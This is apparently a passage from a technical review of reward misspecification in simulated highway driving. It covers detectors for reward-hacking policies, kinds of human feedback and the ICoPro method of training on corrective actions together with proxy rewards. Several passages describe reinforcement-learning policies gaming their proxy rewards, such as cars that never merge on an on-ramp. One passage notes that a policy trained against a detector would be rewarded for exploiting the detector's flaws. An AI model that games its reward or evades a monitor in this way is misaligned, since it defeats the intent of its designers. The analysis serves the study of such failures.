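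| Traffic task | Policies | Problematic | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, speed replaces commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| On-ramp, speed measured near the merge | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

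On the blocked on-ramp task, the two detectors based on averages did little better than guessing, and the one based on the range did better. In every other traffic task, the range detector was the worst of the three. It was the best again in the pandemic simulator, where it scored 88.1% and the average Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 45.2%. Someone with a new task could not know in advance which detector to use.

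Even the better figures are based on very few policies. The bottleneck task has three acceptable policies to compare with nine problematic ones, which makes 27 pairs. A score of 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 of them correctly.

Pan and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies that the detector catches. They chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result, which a developer without labels couldn't do. In the on-ramp task with wrong weights, all three detectors scored 0.824. A detector that flagged all ten policies would have had the same score, because seven of its ten alarms would be correct and it would catch all seven problematic policies.

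Laidlaw and colleagues give a reason to doubt the whole approach of comparing actions. In the glucose simulator, they show a policy whose doses are close to a trusted policy's, usually with only slightly less insulin. Over time the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A detector that compared only doses might well miss this, but one that compared glucose levels would almost certainly catch it. The equivalent on the highway would be to compare the cars' positions and speeds. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a car that does so stands out whatever its policy's action probabilities are.

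Liu and colleagues train a second network to tell apart the situations that two policies get into, and use it to estimate how much of its time a policy spends in situations that a reference policy never enters. They built the estimate to train and evaluate policies, so it is untested as an alarm. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the network found no such situations for any policy, and they suspect that it may have missed rare events.

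A detector of either kind would be most useful during training, to penalise suspicious behaviour. But the policy would then be rewarded for anything that lowers the penalty, including exploiting flaws in the detector. Pan and colleagues point out that detectors would have to withstand this, and none of theirs was built to.

### One car on a five-lane highway

The on-ramp policy's failure is striking to anyone who looks at the ramp. When a policy drives a single car in ordinary traffic, its failures are often less striking and harder to attribute to a cause. Jiang and colleagues trained policies on their proxy rewards alone, as a baseline for their method of adding corrective actions. They trained them with *Rainbow*, a widely used algorithm that learns Q-values and combines several earlier improvements, such as replaying a past experience more often if its Q-value estimate was badly off.

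They describe the results as unstable and say that Rainbow easily settled on poor driving without corrective actions to guide it. On average across the proxy rewards, the methods that used labels, except Rainbow, matched the simulated labeler's speed and share of lane changes about equally well.

Jiang and colleagues track the share of drives with a crash, average distance, average speed, and the share of actions that are lane changes. Distance is the least informative on its own, because a slow car can cover about as much distance as a fast one that crashes. A car that drives at 22 metres per second for the full 50 seconds covers 1,100 metres, and one that drives at 30 metres per second and crashes after 37 seconds covers 1,110. Telling them apart requires both the crash rate and the speed.

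Which of these failures come from the reward depends on which reward was used, and PRExp is the clearest case. Jiang and colleagues also used Rainbow to train the simulated labeler on PRExp, for 330,000 steps instead of the usual 150,000. If a policy trained on PRExp for 150,000 steps drives worse than the labeler, the reward can't be the cause, because both were trained on the same one. Jiang and colleagues add that the labelers would probably improve with longer training too.

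The labeler's own driving shows what a policy learns from this reward. It covers an average of 1,164 metres per drive, which is about 23 metres per second if it finishes its drives and somewhat more if crashes cut some of them short. The cars can reach 30. PRExp, taken literally, gives no extra reward for going faster than 21, so one would expect a policy to cruise at roughly this speed, a little above the threshold. This doesn't prove that the reward is the cause, since slower traffic also holds the car back. About 18% of the labeler's actions are lane changes, for which PRExp gives a bonus. The second simulated labeler, which gets extra reward for staying in the right-hand lanes, drives more slowly, crashes less and changes lanes in only 4% of its actions.

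Jiang and colleagues could never get Rainbow to produce a car that overtakes at high speed with the crash-only reward PR4 alone. When people also supplied 500 corrective actions, they got one that averaged 29 metres per second and crashed in 22% of its drives.

PR4 gives safe drives the same score whether they are fast or slow, but fast overtaking brings some risk, so in practice fast driving scores lower. Without discounting, the car trained with human labels earns an average of −0.22 per drive from PR4, while a slow, safe car earns 0. Rewards that give as little signal as PR4 are slow to learn from, but better optimization of PR4 alone would lead away from the driving that the labelers were asked to teach.

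By contrast, a policy that still crashes often after training on PR4 has failed to maximize its reward, because safe, slow driving is available nearly all the time and gets the highest possible score. Longer training may well help it.

Differences between training runs can also come from either a flawed reward or poor learning, depending on which measurement varies. Jiang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random numbers. Suppose two runs with PR3 or PR4 both avoid crashes, but one car averages 21 metres per second and the other 28. Both have learned the reward perfectly, and the difference in speed is an accident that the reward doesn't prevent. If they differ in crash rate instead, at least one of them has learned badly.

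A third possible cause is that the policy lacks information it needs, which comparing drives can't rule out. Even if the designer's preferred drive scores higher than the policy's own, so that the reward seems fine, more training may not help. With highway-env's default observation, for instance, the policy can't avoid pulling out in front of a faster car coming up from behind, because the observation leaves that car out. In the crash statistics, this would look just like poor learning. To test for it, the designer can add the missing vehicles to the observation, retrain on the same reward, and see whether the crashes during lane changes go away.

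## Choose what to ask of a person

Those tests help explain why a car drives badly, but they don't show what it should have done instead. The designer needs a person's judgment for that, and how much the training algorithm can learn from the answer depends on what the designer asks.

### Four questions about one truck

Suppose the car spends ten seconds behind a truck at 22 metres per second. For the first three seconds, another car is passing on the left. After that the left lane is empty, but the policy idles for the remaining seven seconds.

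| | What the person does | What the algorithm learns | Attention needed | Skill assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action | Watches the recording, picks second 4 and chooses "left" | "Left" beats "idle" in that state | One recording, plus time to find the state | Knowing what each action leads to |
| Takeover | Watches the live drive, takes control and passes the truck | A whole manoeuvre and its consequences | Every second of driving | Driving the simulator |
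| Marked segment | Watches the recording and flags seconds 4 to 10 as bad | Those seconds deserve less reward | One recording, plus setting the limits | Recognizing bad driving |
| Pairwise comparison | Watches this recording and one where the car overtakes, and picks the second | The second deserves a higher total | Two recordings | Recognizing the better drive |

The corrective action covers only one second of driving. It doesn't show how much better "left" is, whether "left" would still be right at second 8, or what the car should do after moving over. The person also never sees how the correction turns out, because the recording shows only the original driving. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a correction has to produce a better trajectory. Its program returns to the start of the segment, lets an expert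 policy drive, and keeps the result only if it earns more reward than the original. When a person names an action from a video, nothing checks whether that action would lead to a better trajectory.

Everyone sees how a takeover turns out, but its timing is hard to interpret. People need time to react, so the mistake usually came before the takeover. If nobody takes over, the person may have approved of the driving, been patient, or been looking at a phone. Following a truck isn't dangerous, so many people would probably wait rather than take over. Supervision also takes a lot of attention, as Jiang and colleagues point out. A supervisor would have had to watch all 42 hours of one of their training runs in real time, whereas the 1,500 ten-second segments they showed their simulated labeler add up to a little over four hours.

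Marking seconds 4 to 10 as bad doesn't identify the fault. The car may have been too slow, too close to the truck or in the wrong lane, and a policy could avoid the marked behaviour by braking. One remedy is to ask for a reason as well. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) describes a method that lets people explain their verdict on a trajectory, though the experiments used simulated feedback.

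Pairwise comparisons have a similar problem. The overtaking car was faster, but it also changed lanes, and from this one answer the algorithm might learn to reward lane changes in themselves. More pairs can resolve this ambiguity, but they can't introduce a new way of driving, because people can only compare or mark what the car has already done. If the policy never overtakes, no recording shows it overtaking, so the person can't ask for it this way. A corrective action or a takeover lets them ask for it, which matters more than anything else in the table when a policy is too cautious to overtake.

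The kinds of feedback also differ in how many answers they allow. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats each kind as a choice from a set of options. A comparison has two options, or three with ties. A single correction to a ten-second segment has 41, because a person can choose one of four other actions in any of ten states or leave the segment alone. One correction can carry about five times as much information as a comparison without ties (5.4 bits against 1), but it also takes more thought and gives the person more ways to make a mistake.

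Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, three of them from highway-env. Comparisons, the usual choice, did no better overall than the alternatives. The best results generally came from scores for groups of similar states and actions, though they acknowledge that these would be hard to collect from people. Programs gave all the feedback, with 10,000 items of each kind. For people, it would be fairer to allow each kind the same hours of work, since a comparison might take half a minute and a demonstration several minutes.

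Some designs combine two kinds of feedback. In the user study of *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), people in a driving task chose between two actions. In the truck scene, the question would be "left or idle?" This question is as easy to answer as a comparison and as specific as a correction, but the program has to find the right moment to ask it.

### A labeling session

Jiang and colleagues' user study shows how collecting corrective actions works in practice. Labelers didn't have to drive first. They read a page of instructions, watched an example video to get used to the simulator, and then went through a cycle:

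1. The current policy drives for a while, and a program picks ten-second segments at random, without overlap.
2. The labeler watches a segment on video, in a corner of the screen.
3. If all the actions look fine, the labeler ticks a box to pass the segment.
4. If not, the labeler picks a state from the other windows on the screen and chooses a better action for it.
5. Training waits for the answers, updates the policy and starts again.

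The method stores only the corrections. A pass therefore adds no label, whether the labeler liked the driving, couldn't decide or was getting bored.

The instructions list the five actions and the crash-only reward, and the goal is to drive at top speed without crashing, overtaking where possible. This goal practically determines the answer in the truck scene, where even someone who would happily follow the truck on their own commute should choose "left". The 500 labels are therefore evidence of how people apply a goal the researchers wrote, and only weak evidence of what those people would want as passengers.

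The wording is also vague about the most important question, how much risk a faster drive is worth, so one labeler may send the car into a tight gap while another waits for a bigger one. Like the hand-written rewards, it leaves out comfort, following distance and other drivers. The same labelers would probably have chosen fewer lane changes if they had been asked to imagine a child asleep in the back seat.

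Leaving the instructions out wouldn't solve this, because each labeler would then apply their own standard and the policy would learn from a mixture of them. It seems better to publish the wording, as Jiang and colleagues did, and to have a few people label the same segments under different instructions. If their answers change a lot, the instructions strongly influence the labels.

### Which segments to show

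People can watch only a fraction of the driving. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated experiments, the policy drove for 1,000 seconds between rounds of labeling, and the labeler saw ten segments that made up a tenth of that time.

Randomly selected segments fairly represent how the car usually drives, but most of them may be uneventful. A mistake that occurs in one segment out of 100 has a 10% chance of appearing in a given round. Over the 150 rounds, it would appear about 15 times if it stayed that common. A mistake ten times rarer might appear once or twice.

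Another option is to show the drives that score highest on the proxy reward. This is a good way to catch reward hacking. On the blocked on-ramp, for example, the top-scoring drives would be the ones where cars never merge. But it hides crashes and other failures of learning, which score badly. The top-scoring drives may also look much the same. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) warns that people comparing overly similar trajectories may give unreliable answers, and therefore keeps worse ones in the pool. With a crash-only reward, the method hardly works, because every safe drive gets the same top score.

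A third option is to ask people about the pairs where the reward model is least certain. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained several reward models on the same answers and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse in some tasks. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random for a simulated four-legged robot, even though the simulated labeler called more of the uncertain pairs ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was no better than choosing at random, and it was slower.

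This approach can fail when a model is confident but wrong. If every recording so far shows the car waiting behind trucks, several models trained on those recordings may well agree about overtaking, so no one is asked about it.

Uncertainty is not the only consideration. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that questions should be simple and varied, show good trajectories and come from the current policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws its questions from recent drives, as Jiang and colleagues' procedure does, so that people don't spend time judging behavior that the policy no longer shows. A more recent method, *UBP2* (2026), ranks all stored pairs by a mix of uncertainty and predicted preference, on the grounds that the usual rules ignore how good the driving is and search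 only a small batch at a time.

Most of this evidence comes from robots and games, so it's unclear which rule for choosing segments is best for highway driving. A sensible default might be to ask people about a mix of random, high-scoring and uncertain segments. Only the random segments can be used to estimate how often the car drives badly.

### What labelers believe about the car

Two people who want the same things from a car can still disagree about the same overtaking manoeuvre if one expects the car to manage such manoeuvres reliably and the other expects it to misjudge the next one.

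Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such expectations change people's answers. They recorded drives in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group first watched a video of the car obeying the rules and overtaking a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of recordings. Both drives in a pair were legal, followed the same path and lasted equally long, but one was faster and left less room for error.

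Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. Dandekar and colleagues randomly removed eight of these to get three groups of 46. They used only the answers given with extreme confidence and averaged them for each participant.

People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one roughly 66% of the time. People who had seen no video didn't differ significantly from either group.

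This is decent evidence that a short video can change preferences, but filtering out participants weakens it somewhat. Participants saw the videos before the attention checks, and a video may also affect how confident people feel, so the remaining groups may differ in more than their beliefs about the car.

Jiang and colleagues' labelers also watched an example video. If it showed a well-trained car, it may have made them more willing to ask for risky manoeuvres than the policy's skill justified. But they then watched many segments of the policy itself driving, which should have corrected any false impression of its skill.

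Dandekar and colleagues argue that a labeler should ideally have an accurate view of how well the car can drive after training on the answers. They illustrate this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid next to a cliff and sometimes moves at random. When half of its moves were random, training on labels based on perfect control led it to walk too close to the edge. Its average return was −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the right amount of randomness. Excessive pessimism also lowered the score of an agent with perfect control, from 7.92 with accurate labels to 3.47 with labels based on half its moves being random. However, when 10% of moves were random, labels based on perfect control did best.

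They recommend describing the car's known limits to labelers, or regularly showing them a representative sample of its current driving. Showing only flattering clips would manipulate them. Showing current driving doesn't fully fit the theory, because the car drives terribly early in training, and labelers who see this may reject any overtaking, including the kind it could soon learn to do safely.

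### How simulated labelers work

Most simulated labelers are fairly simple programs that look up the answer in a reward or a trained policy (some newer systems use language models). For corrective actions, Jiang and colleagues' program has its own Q-values, $Q^L$, from a policy trained earlier. In each segment it looks for the state where the car's action $a$ falls furthest short of the labeler's choice $a^L$,

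$$Q^L(s,a^L) - Q^L(s,a)$$

and it answers with $a^L$. It gave 1,500 labels for 1,500 segments, so it never passed one, however good the driving.

In the truck scene, a program like this could identify second 4 as the best time to move left, while a person would more likely pick the moment the problem became obvious. The program also has the belief problem, because its Q-values estimate what happens if the labeler's own policy drives from then on. It may therefore recommend a gap that the labeler's policy could handle but the learner can't. The program uses the same table of numbers as the policy, whereas a person watching a video may notice a car coming up from behind that the table leaves out, and give a correction that doesn't correspond to anything in the policy's input.

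For comparisons, the simplest program adds up the reward in each segment and picks the higher total. Lee and colleagues call this the oracle and add five variants, each with a single human weakness:

- One chooses at random to some degree, and errs more often when the totals are close.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One pays more attention to the end of a clip. In a ten-second segment, the first second would count 39% as much as the last.
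- One declares a tie when the totals are close.
- One skips a pair when both segments are bad.

The two algorithms tested coped well with ties and skipped pairs, but often did poorly when labels were wrong. Metz and colleagues' program leaves out pairs with nearly equal rewards, which people would find hardest to compare.

Jiang and colleagues imitated human error by replacing some corrective actions with random ones. If the program draws from all five actions, about a fifth of the replacements will be correct by chance, so making 25% of the labels random makes about 20% of them wrong. Some of these errors would be absurd, such as braking on an empty road, whereas a person is more likely to make a plausible mistake, such as misjudging a gap.

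More importantly, people make the same mistake repeatedly. Collecting more answers helps when errors are random. With 10% of answers wrong at random, about 90 of 100 comparisons between waiting and overtaking still favour the right choice. But if most labelers misjudge distances in a bird's-eye video, more answers only make the algorithm more confident in the error. Simulations of labelers mostly leave out these shared errors, as well as fatigue, misread instructions and changes of mind.

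Researchers can measure some human errors by telling people which reward to apply. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) showed participants a reward for each colour of tile on a grid, then collected 25 demonstrations under time pressure and 25 comparisons from each person. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could identify any departure as an error. A similar test should be possible on a simulated highway.

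HMIway-env models people in more detail, though they are drivers rather than labelers. Besides the caution setting, Gopinath and colleagues give the driver a state of mind that switches between attentive and distracted. A distracted driver repeats the last action. In one of their examples, an attentive driver has a 20% chance of becoming distracted at each step and a distracted one has an 80% chance of recovering, so the driver is distracted one step in five on average. An alert from the car changes both probabilities, by an amount that depends on how receptive the driver is. For an unreceptive driver, the alert cuts the distracted share to one step in ten while it lasts. Gopinath and colleagues used the model to train a system that warns drivers, but a designer could also use such a model to simulate a supervisor who takes over too late.

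They also checked the model with 500 licensed American drivers, who rated eight videos on a four-point scale from very safe to not at all safe. The ratings for a single video typically had a standard deviation of about one point. More distracted driving generally looked less safe, but one video of a cautious, mildly distracted driver ranked among the riskiest because of a single lane change, even though the car kept plenty of distance. Gopinath and colleagues suspect that viewers' own driving habits explain some of the disagreement among them. A simulated labeler with one fixed reward doesn't reproduce this disagreement, so an experiment that uses one can't show what happens when the next labeler wants something different.

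## Train on corrective actions together with the proxy reward

Training has to use labelers' corrective actions to improve driving even in the many seconds that nobody looked at. This is hard because there are so few corrective actions. Jiang and colleagues collect labels for at most 1% of the driving, and a policy that only copied those labels would have little guidance for the rest. The proxy reward scores every second, but it leaves out part of what people want.

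The ICoPro algorithm (iterative learning from corrective actions and proxy rewards) trains a single set of Q-values on both. It first appeared in October 2024, and a revised version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

### Three phases

ICoPro repeats the same round many times, 150 in the highway experiments. Each round has three phases:

1. The policy drives for 1,000 seconds, and a labeler corrects one action in each of ten segments. The driving goes into one store, with its proxy rewards, and the corrections go into another.
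2. Training fits the Q-values to all the corrections collected so far. It stops when the action with the highest Q-value matches the correction in more than 98% of the labeled states. The proxy reward plays no part in this phase.
3. Training goes through the last 100 rounds of driving twice, now using the proxy reward, while the corrections stay in the mix.

In the third phase, every batch of 128 recorded seconds comes with a batch of 128 corrections. For the first 100 rounds, the store holds 100 recorded seconds for every correction, so each correction comes up about 200 times per round and each recorded second only twice. A single correction therefore has a lot of influence, even if it is wrong.

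### The margin loss

Corrections enter the training through the *margin loss*. For a state $s$ with the correction $a^L$, it is

$$\max_{a}\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a^L,a)\big]-Q(s,a^L)$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the correction itself and 0.05 for every other action. In words: add 0.05 to the Q-value of each of the other actions, take the highest number on the list, and subtract the Q-value of the correction.

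Suppose the car is closing in on a truck and picks "faster", and the labeler answers "left". The Q-values here are invented:

| Action | Q-value | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Left (the correction) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Faster | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Idle | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Slower | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The highest number in the last column is 0.97, so the loss is 0.97 − 0.88 = 0.09. To reduce it, training raises "left" and lowers "faster". Once "faster" drops below "idle", training lowers "idle" instead. The loss reaches zero when "left" leads every other action by at least 0.05, for instance when "left" is at 0.94 and "faster" and "idle" are both at 0.89.

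The labeler only judged "left" to be better than what the car did, but the loss treats it as the best of all five actions, and the formula doesn't include the action the labeler rejected. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticizes a family of earlier correction-based methods for a similar assumption, that the corrected action is optimal. The assumption is more reasonable on this highway, where the labeler picks from the same five actions as the car. Still, someone who answers "slower" to stop the car from tailgating may also find "left" acceptable. A less strict loss would only require the correction to beat the action it replaces, but the policy might then switch to a third action that nobody has judged.

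The effect of a 0.05 margin depends on the proxy reward. Under PR1, which rewards speed, a fast and safe drive has a return of 39.5, so the margin can do little more than change the ranking of actions with similar Q-values. Under PR4, which only penalizes crashes, an immediate crash has a return of -1, so 0.05 is equivalent to a five-percentage-point difference in the risk of an immediate crash. On an open road where all five actions are safe, their Q-values under PR4 should all be 0. The margin loss then either raises the Q-value of "left" above 0, a return that PR4 never gives, or lowers the others below 0, as if those actions might cause a crash. Either way, the Q-values no longer estimate the return accurately. The same distortion also leads the policy to prefer overtaking, which PR4 doesn't reward.

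Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, used the same loss to train policies for 42 Atari games from recordings of people playing. During the first million steps, their policies scored higher than policies trained without recordings in 41 of the games. They eventually beat the best human demonstration in 14, so the margin loss need not hold a policy to the level of the person it learns from. (These policies also had the game's own score as a reward, which is a luxury in driving.)

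Their reason for using the margin doesn't quite carry over to corrections, though. A recording of a person playing shows what happened after the person's action, but not what would have happened after the alternatives. Ordinary Q-learning might accidentally give one of those untried actions a high value and then spread the error to earlier states. The margin prevents this by keeping the values of untried actions below that of the demonstrated one. With corrective actions, the recording shows what happened after the car's own action, and the correction is the untried action.

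### What the reward losses add

If the corrections have made "left" the best action behind a truck, the car moves left when it comes up behind one in the next round, and the result goes into the store with its proxy reward. Training then has evidence from driving of how well the correction works, at least as measured by the proxy.

Two losses bring this evidence into the Q-values. One is the usual squared error over one second, and the other does the same over 20 seconds:

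$$\Big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{19}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^{20}\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_{t+20},a')\Big]\Big)^2$$

The 20-second loss matters because ICoPro refreshes $\bar Q$, the older copy of the network, only twice per round, at the start of each pass through the recorded driving. With the one-second loss alone, a change in a state's value would therefore travel back through a drive by two seconds per round, apart from whatever the network generalizes. The 20-second loss can carry it back 40 seconds. So if a correction has made second 40 of a drive more valuable, the decisions that led there can gain value within one round.

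Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the longer loss has no proper theoretical basis when the goal is a policy that always picks the best action. The 20 rewards depend on what the car did at the time, possibly many rounds ago when it drove badly. Suppose the car overtakes a truck safely in second 4 and hits another car in second 15 because of an unrelated mistake. The 20-second loss counts the crash against the overtaking, while the one-second loss uses only the best continuation. Even a perfectly trained policy would produce some of this noise, since 1% of its actions are random and about 18% of 20-second stretches contain at least one random action.

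Hester and colleagues give another reason that both losses are necessary. If training used only the margin loss, nothing would make the value at one second consistent with the value at the next. The values could rank actions correctly in every labeled state and still be useless for predicting how the drive turns out.

### Pseudo-labels

That leaves the recorded states without a correction, which are about 99% of them. ICoPro gives each one a *pseudo-label*, the action with the highest value according to $\bar Q$, and applies the margin loss to it as if a labeler had chosen it. The complete loss for the third phase is

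$$L = L_{1} + L_{20} + 0.5\,L_{\text{corrections}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{pseudo}}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_{20}$ are the reward losses and the last two terms are margin losses.

During the first pass, the pseudo-labels come from the network right after it has been fitted to the corrections. If that network has learned from a few corrections to move left behind trucks whenever the lane is free, it will choose "left" in hundreds of similar states, and the pseudo-labels will train it to keep that choice as training on the proxy reward continues. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the number of labels needed and to keep the policy from changing too fast.

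Where the policy is wrong and nobody has corrected it, the pseudo-label repeats the mistake and the margin reinforces it. This applies even to states that a labeler has seen. If the car idles behind a truck from second 4 to second 10 and the labeler corrects second 4, the other six seconds count as unlabeled and may well get the pseudo-label "idle". Jiang and colleagues expect the pseudo-labels to improve during training, which seems plausible if the corrections generalize.

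ICoPro also gives pseudo-labels to the states in a segment that a person has passed, although a pass could count as approval of all ten actions.

### The highway experiment

In the main experiment, the simulated labeler trained on PRExp gave 1,500 corrections over 150,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues trained ICoPro with each of the five proxy rewards, ran every combination five times, and compared it with six other methods:

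| Method | Trains on the proxy reward | How it uses the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | yes | not at all |
| BC-L | no | imitates all the labels from a finished ICoPro run |
| HGDAgger-L | no | repeats ICoPro's first two phases |
| DQfD-I | yes | margin loss in the third phase, without pseudo-labels or a separate fitting phase |
| PVP-I | no | pulls the correction's Q-value towards 1 and the rejected action's towards −1 |
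| PVP-IR | yes | same as PVP-I |

DQfD-I is an adaptation of Hester and colleagues' algorithm. The two PVP methods adapt proxy value propagation, which its developers designed for takeovers.

The methods that used labels all matched the labeler's speed and lane changes about equally well, so they differed mainly in crash rate and distance. On those two measures, ICoPro and DQfD-I performed similarly and were significantly better than HGDAgger-L and the PVP methods.

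This pattern makes sense because driving speed and lane-change frequency are habits that a policy can copy from a modest number of examples. Avoiding crashes depends on consequences over several seconds in situations that rarely repeat exactly, and 1,500 labels cover few of those. All five proxy rewards penalize crashes, so they supply the information that imitation lacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward with a crash penalty helps a policy that learns from corrections, but it didn't test a reward that is wrong about crashes.

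The comparisons have some weaknesses. In a fifth of the runs, the proxy reward was PRExp, the same reward that produced the labeler, so the labels and the proxy reward did not conflict. Success also means driving like the labeler, which averages 24 metres per second and crashes in 10% of its drives. Besides lacking corrections, the Rainbow baseline uses different rules from ICoPro for exploring and for choosing which past experiences to replay, and its batches contain 32 recorded seconds instead of 128. By a rough count, both perform about 150,000 updates, so ICoPro processes around four times as much recorded driving, in addition to receiving the labels.

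Jiang and colleagues blame the poor results of the PVP methods on the fixed targets of 1 and −1, which don't suit rewards with other scales. That is convincing for PVP-IR, because a good action can be worth more than 30 points under PR1, and pulling its value towards 1 makes it look much worse than it is. But PVP-I ignores the proxy reward, so the scale of the reward can't be its problem. It may need labels for more than one second in a hundred. RLIF-I, another adaptation of a method designed for takeovers, probably needs more labels too. It gives a reward of −1 for every corrected action and 0 for everything else. It learned nothing, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the sparse labels.

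### Which parts matter

On the highway, most of ICoPro's refinements made little difference. The full method did only slightly better than the version without the fitting phase or the version without pseudo-labels, and DQfD-I, which lacks both, was about as good. Jiang and colleagues trained each of these reduced versions three times, which is too few to be confident about small differences.

However, when Jiang and colleagues dropped the corrections from the third phase, the algorithm did worse than the full version, both with and without pseudo-labels, as they had expected. The recorded driving doesn't contain the corrected actions, so the reward losses can undo what the model learned in the fitting phase. Someone who wants to try this kind of training on a highway with five actions could therefore start with DQfD-I, which is simpler, and add the rest if necessary.

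It was more often necessary in Atari games, where the policy usually chooses from 18 actions. In Boxing with 500 labels, ICoPro scored 61 points, compared with 41 without pseudo-labels and 19 without the fitting phase. The labeler scored 66. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 points for ICoPro. Corrections didn't always help, though. In Hero, Rainbow scored about 19,400 with the proxy reward alone, while ICoPro scored 17,900 with 8,000 labels and 23,300 with 16,000.

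In these Atari games, Jiang and colleagues trained the labelers on the same proxy reward as the learner, only for longer. The corrections therefore contain no preference that the reward lacks. They only help the learner learn sooner what more training on that reward would teach it, so the Atari results are evidence about faster learning and not much evidence about whether corrections can repair a wrong goal.

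### A labeler with different habits

Jiang and colleagues repeated the highway experiment with the simulated labeler that favours the right-hand lanes. This labeler averages 22.3 metres per second and crashes in 2% of its drives. They again report that ICoPro was closer to the labeler than the baselines were.

But three of the five proxy rewards they wrote for this labeler give extra credit for driving further to the right, so a policy could learn to keep right from those rewards without any corrections. Only the two crash-only rewards, PR3 and PR4, test whether corrections alone can teach a preference for the right-hand lanes. Combining this labeler with the first set of rewards would have been more informative. In that set, PRExp and PR2 reward lane changes, which the labeler hardly ever makes, so the corrections would have conflicted with the reward.

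### Wrong corrections

Jiang and colleagues made some of the simulated labeler's corrections random. ICoPro still performed well with all five proxy rewards as long as fewer than about 25% of the corrections were random. With 50% random, the policies still drove significantly better than the labeler would if half of its actions were random.

That last comparison is easier to win than it sounds, because a policy that learns from the labels of a driver who acts at random every other second doesn't have to copy the randomness. If the replacements are drawn evenly from the five actions, the right action still makes up 60% of the labels and each wrong one 10%. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of situation would mostly choose the right action without the proxy reward. To credit the reward, one would have to train HGDAgger-L on the same noisy labels and show that it does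 worse.

It's a little surprising that ICoPro still works when a quarter of its labels are random, because its fitting phase aims to match 98% of them. About 300 of the 1,500 labels are then wrong, and by the last round the network can miss no more than 30, so it has to learn at least 270 wrong labels. Perhaps it stores them as isolated exceptions that rarely affect other states, or perhaps the third phase undoes them before each evaluation.

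Random errors are also the easiest kind to tolerate. For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues gave ICoPro labelers that were bad at the task, so they also picked the wrong moments to correct. In Pong, the worst labeler lost by around 15 points per game, but a policy trained with ICoPro on its corrections still won by more than 10. More corrections from a bad labeler sometimes made the result worse, though. The proxy reward in Pong is the game's score, so this result shows that a nearly correct reward can make up for poor labels. They didn't run the test on the highway, where the proxy reward is more flawed. The right-lane labeler isn't a substitute for a bad labeler there, since it has different habits and crashes less.

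### Corrections from people

The study with human labelers used PR4 as the proxy reward. The preprint gives the number of corrections as 500, and the published version as "less than 500". Jiang and colleagues compared ICoPro with imitation of the same human labels:

| | Average speed | Drives with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| ICoPro with human corrections | 29.02 m/s | 22% |
| Imitation of the same corrections | 27.90 m/s | 41% |

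The speed must come from the corrections, since PR4 doesn't reward speed and imitation alone is nearly as fast. The lower crash rate is consistent with the expected effect of the crash penalty. The corrections and the penalty therefore seem to contribute the same things as they did with simulated labelers. This is encouraging, but the car still crashes in 22% of its drives, which is far from safe.

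The human corrections may also have taught the car about crashes. In two of the four example highway corrections that Jiang and colleagues publish, the person replaced an action that led to a crash. A labeler watching video can see the collision, go back to the second before it, and change "faster" to "slower". Someone supervising a live drive has to correct the action without knowing what will happen next.

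It is hard to judge how reliable the comparison is. If each crash rate comes from 50 drives, as in the paper's other evaluations, the difference of 19 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. A rate of 41% isn't possible with exactly 50 drives, so that figure may be an average over several evaluations. The margin accounts only for random variation in traffic between test drives, not for how much the result would change with another training run or another labeler. The published plots also show only the variation between drives.

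Jiang and colleagues don't report how many people took part, how they recruited them, or how long the labeling took. One person may have taught the car to overtake, or ten people may have given around 50 corrections each, in which case it would be useful to know whether they agreed. The study also doesn't compare ICoPro with DQfD-I on human labels, so it doesn't show whether ICoPro's extra parts help with real people.

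A similar study with the game Seaquest may be the clearest evidence that corrections can teach a policy a goal that the proxy reward leaves out. The player controls a submarine and should rescue divers, but the proxy reward counts only the fish the player shoots. With human corrections, the policy rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 for imitation and 1.9 for the simulated labeler, which had trained on the proxy reward for 46 times as many steps.

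### Do the two signals correct each other?

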